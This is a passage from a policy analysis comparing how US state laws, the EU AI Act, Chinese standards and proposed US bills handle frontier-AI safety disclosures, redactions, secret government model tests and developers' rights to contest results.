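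| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (Commission tests and fines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | August 2026 |
| What must be published | The developer's safety framework, including its capability thresholds; summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same as California, plus a summary of each audit and the redacted audit report | No duty to publish the Commission's tests or their results |
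| Who may redact, and why | The developer, for trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | The same | The same | Whoever supplied a document can claim confidentiality; the Commission decides |
| Who can check a redaction | No official has this task | No official has this task, but the regulator can make further reporting rules | An auditor whom the developer hires | The Commission, and the developer's approved outside experts for most of the file |
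| How a developer can contest a decision | By defending a civil suit from the attorney general | The same, plus a hearing before fines for registration failures | The same as New York | By answering preliminary findings, then going to the EU's Court of Justice |

Fair notice is hardly an issue under the state laws, because large developers write much of the standard themselves. They choose and publish their own capability thresholds and can be fined for breaking their own framework, which gives them a reason to choose vague thresholds. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 does not prescribe any particular standards for the disclosures.

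### Redactions that nobody has to check

In all three states, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. But SB 53 gives those bodies no specific power to inspect what a developer has redacted.

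Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticised earlier versions of the state bills for letting developers redact trade secrets. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and the secrecy makes it valuable. A developer with an efficient new testing method might lawfully remove the whole description of it, and a developer with a weaker claim risks little by trying to do the same. Most of the bills at that stage let the attorney general ask for the unredacted text, but the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not include this right.

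An attorney general could still sue a developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and would probably obtain the unredacted original during the case. But the attorney general would first have to suspect, from the redacted version, that something was wrong.

Illinois comes closest to an independent check. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes. The audit covers compliance with the section that limits redactions, so the auditor should examine those too. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read material on its premises. The state receives the audit report with the developer's redactions, but the law also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so its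 drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some.

Hattingh would not let trade secrecy justify a redaction if the public needed the information to understand a catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's case and considering other ways to disclose the substance. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow similar challenges, and the public can petition for one. The same idea would work for a government-run test, as long as someone other than the regulator reviewed the regulator's redactions.

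The state laws barely address test items. They require only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can leave the items out without redacting anything. If it had to redact them, it could not cite the risk of contamination, which is not a permitted ground. Martinez (2025) points out that California's right to redact covers only published documents, although developers often hold outside evaluators' information under confidentiality agreements. If an evaluator's test items reached a state agency, the evaluator would have to rely on any confidentiality rules that bound the agency.

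### Trade secrets as property

Trade secrets can be property under the US Constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government would be taking Monsanto's property if it disclosed pesticide data that the company had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Data submitted after Congress withdrew the promise did not have this protection. Hattingh worries that generous redaction rights will lead AI companies to expect secrecy, which will make stricter disclosure laws harder to pass later.

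The ruling gives a regulator that licenses a private test another reason to settle disclosure rights in the contract, including the right to publish retired items, because it may otherwise have to pay for them later. A regulator that writes its own test has no private owner to compensate, so it can't withhold the items from a developer on that ground.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has used the property argument against another California law, AB 2013. That law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI sued in December 2025, just before the law took effect, arguing that it took the company's trade secrets, compelled speech and was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He accepted that details of training data could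 be trade secrets in principle, but xAI had not explained what was distinctive about its own. That ruling did not finally decide either the trade-secret or the vagueness claim. A regulator that defends its own secrecy in general terms may find judges equally unimpressed, at least where the material is not classified.

### When the European Commission runs the test

The European Commission has been able to test general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can do so to check whether a developer is complying with the AI Act, if documents have not settled the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission's consolidated text of *Article 92* requires a request for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The Commission does not have to disclose the test items or a pass mark.

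Procedural rules followed on August 10. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. This addresses a leak that Trask and colleagues identified, in which an evaluator using a developer's ordinary interface reveals every prompt to the developer. But it also leaves the developer with no record of its own model's answers. A developer that later disputes the grades will have to rely on the Commission's copy, which the regulation does not expressly require the Commission to keep.

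A developer facing a fine receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted file if they accept the Commission's terms. They can't be employees of the developer, and they must tell the Commission if they join the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end. These terms are close to the trusted-expert access described earlier, but they don't expressly bar the experts from advising on model training.

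The right of access does not cover confidential information or the Commission's internal documents. It is unclear whether test items and graded answers fall within this exception. If they do, the Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, but the developer can't demand the rest. The regulation lets the Commission weigh the harm of disclosure against the developer's right to be heard, but only where the harm would fall on whoever submitted the document. That balancing might therefore apply to a private test-maker's items but not to items written by the Commission's staff. *Kadi II* is a reason to read the exception narrowly, since EU judges must be able to examine the evidence for a decision.

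Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and their appointed experts to protect trade secrets and source code, as well as the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits. The Commission could argue against showing a test still in use to anyone on the developer's side, because that would make its next investigation less effective.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

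The right to see the file applies only in proceedings that may lead to a fine. Before opening such proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an infringement on a first look at the evidence. The developer would then rely mainly on Article 94, which gives it the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its order and explain how to challenge it. Normally the developer gets at least ten working days to respond before the order is made, but in an emergency the Commission may hear it only afterwards, "as soon as possible".

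A test result can also help bring a model under the AI Act's stricter duties. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less computation than the 10²⁵ floating-point operations above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The criteria include the model's results on benchmarks and capability evaluations. Article 52 lets the developer request a reassessment based on new reasons, but only six months or more after the designation, when it may already have replaced the model.

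### China's published pass marks

China gives developers unusually exact instructions for testing. A company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. TC260-003, a technical document from a national standards committee, set out the details in 2024. Under it, providers build their own bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

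The refusal tests use separate question banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, took effect in November 2025.

These rules mostly concern what a model is willing to write rather than what it can do, but they show that a government can publish risk categories, sample sizes and pass marks without publishing the questions. However, the provider writes the questions and can prepare its model for them, so officials also run their own tests, which are less transparent. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou company that had failed its first official test. The company did not know why it had failed, so the published pass marks were little help. It asked other developers what to change and passed on its second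 attempt, after a process lasting months.

### Proposals in Congress

The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals as of December 4, 2026, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. They include Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft and would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

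Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. A dispute over a secret test would be most expensive under such a scheme, because the developer could not sell the model while it argued about the score. That developer would need written reasons and a quick appeal more than one that only had to file reports. Another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, avoids part of the problem by using a published computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to De Mooy.

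### What outsiders can be told

The public can learn a good deal about a secret test without seeing the test items. De Mooy calls for annual unclassified statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She also wants unclassified summaries for Congress and prompt public notice, with reasons, whenever a review leads to a restriction. In her view, classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

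De Mooy would make the outcomes clear by limiting them to five: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This default would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous one through. Allowing one short extension, with written reasons, would reduce that risk.

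The annual reports that state laws already require are much narrower. They must give anonymised totals of safety incidents, but need not include figures on test results or on how long officials take to decide. California's reports begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

A reporting duty also has to remain in force when policy changes. De Mooy notes that, days after the June 2026 executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. She proposes that an agency failing to report should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that repeated failures should send the scheme back to the legislature for renewal.

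STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is a good template for describing an individual test. It covers how the test relates to a real threat, how it was built and graded, how testers elicited the model's capabilities, how the model scored against human experts or other baselines, and how the results were interpreted. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for developers reporting on their own models, but a regulator could follow nearly all of it without revealing questions still in use. The main difficulty would be the example question, where the regulator could use a retired one.

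For the regulator in the invented case, the figures in an annual report might look like this.

| Subject | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Models reviewed | 12, from five developers |
| Time to a decision | 18 days at the median; 41 days at most |
| Outcomes | Seven released, three released with conditions, two restricted |
| Challenges | Two, of which one succeeded |
| Grading errors in a random check | Nine in 300 answers |

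The success rate for challenges is 50%, but two cases are too few to show how reliable the test is, and developers are more likely to challenge results they suspect. The random check is more useful because it includes decisions that nobody contested. It found an error rate of 3%, and the true rate is probably between 1% and 6%. On a 200-item test, 3% means about six wrong grades. Some would cancel out, but seven were enough to change the result in the invented case, so readers would know to treat borderline designations with caution.

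Removing names would not make the report anonymous when there are only five developers. If one company postponed a release and the report listed one restriction for the same period, its competitors would guess the connection. That hardly matters for a model already on sale, because customers notice when they lose access. Secrecy is easier to justify for an unreleased model. Hattingh notes that even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability can be a trade secret. The regulator could leave restrictions on unreleased models out of the public breakdown until release and give legislators the full figures in confidence.

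### Developers that officials do not call

Smaller companies have the most to gain from published criteria. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish its review framework. They argued that secrecy could entrench the largest labs, since officials had left most smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. A large lab can ask an official what a vague term means, but a start-up without that access has to guess, and may delay a release or pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

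Open-weight developers also have less chance to correct a mistake, because they can't add safeguards to copies that others have already downloaded. The 2026 framework reportedly exempts open models, but it is risky for developers to rely on an exemption they know about only from the press. A mandatory law might not include one.

A published criterion, like those in the state laws, can help a small company work out whether it is covered. Suppose a start-up adapts another company's open model, whose original training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The start-up can tell from California's definition that it isn't a frontier developer, because it has not used that much computing itself. If the law used a secret capability threshold instead, a few weeks of cheap additional training could make the start-up's model covered, and the start-up could not find out without asking the regulator.

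California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A computing threshold does well on the first two criteria, though outsiders may have to estimate how much computing a developer used. A public capability threshold with a good task description lets a developer get a rough answer after training but before release. If the threshold is classified, the developer can't work out the answer itself at any stage, and outsiders can't check what officials tell it.
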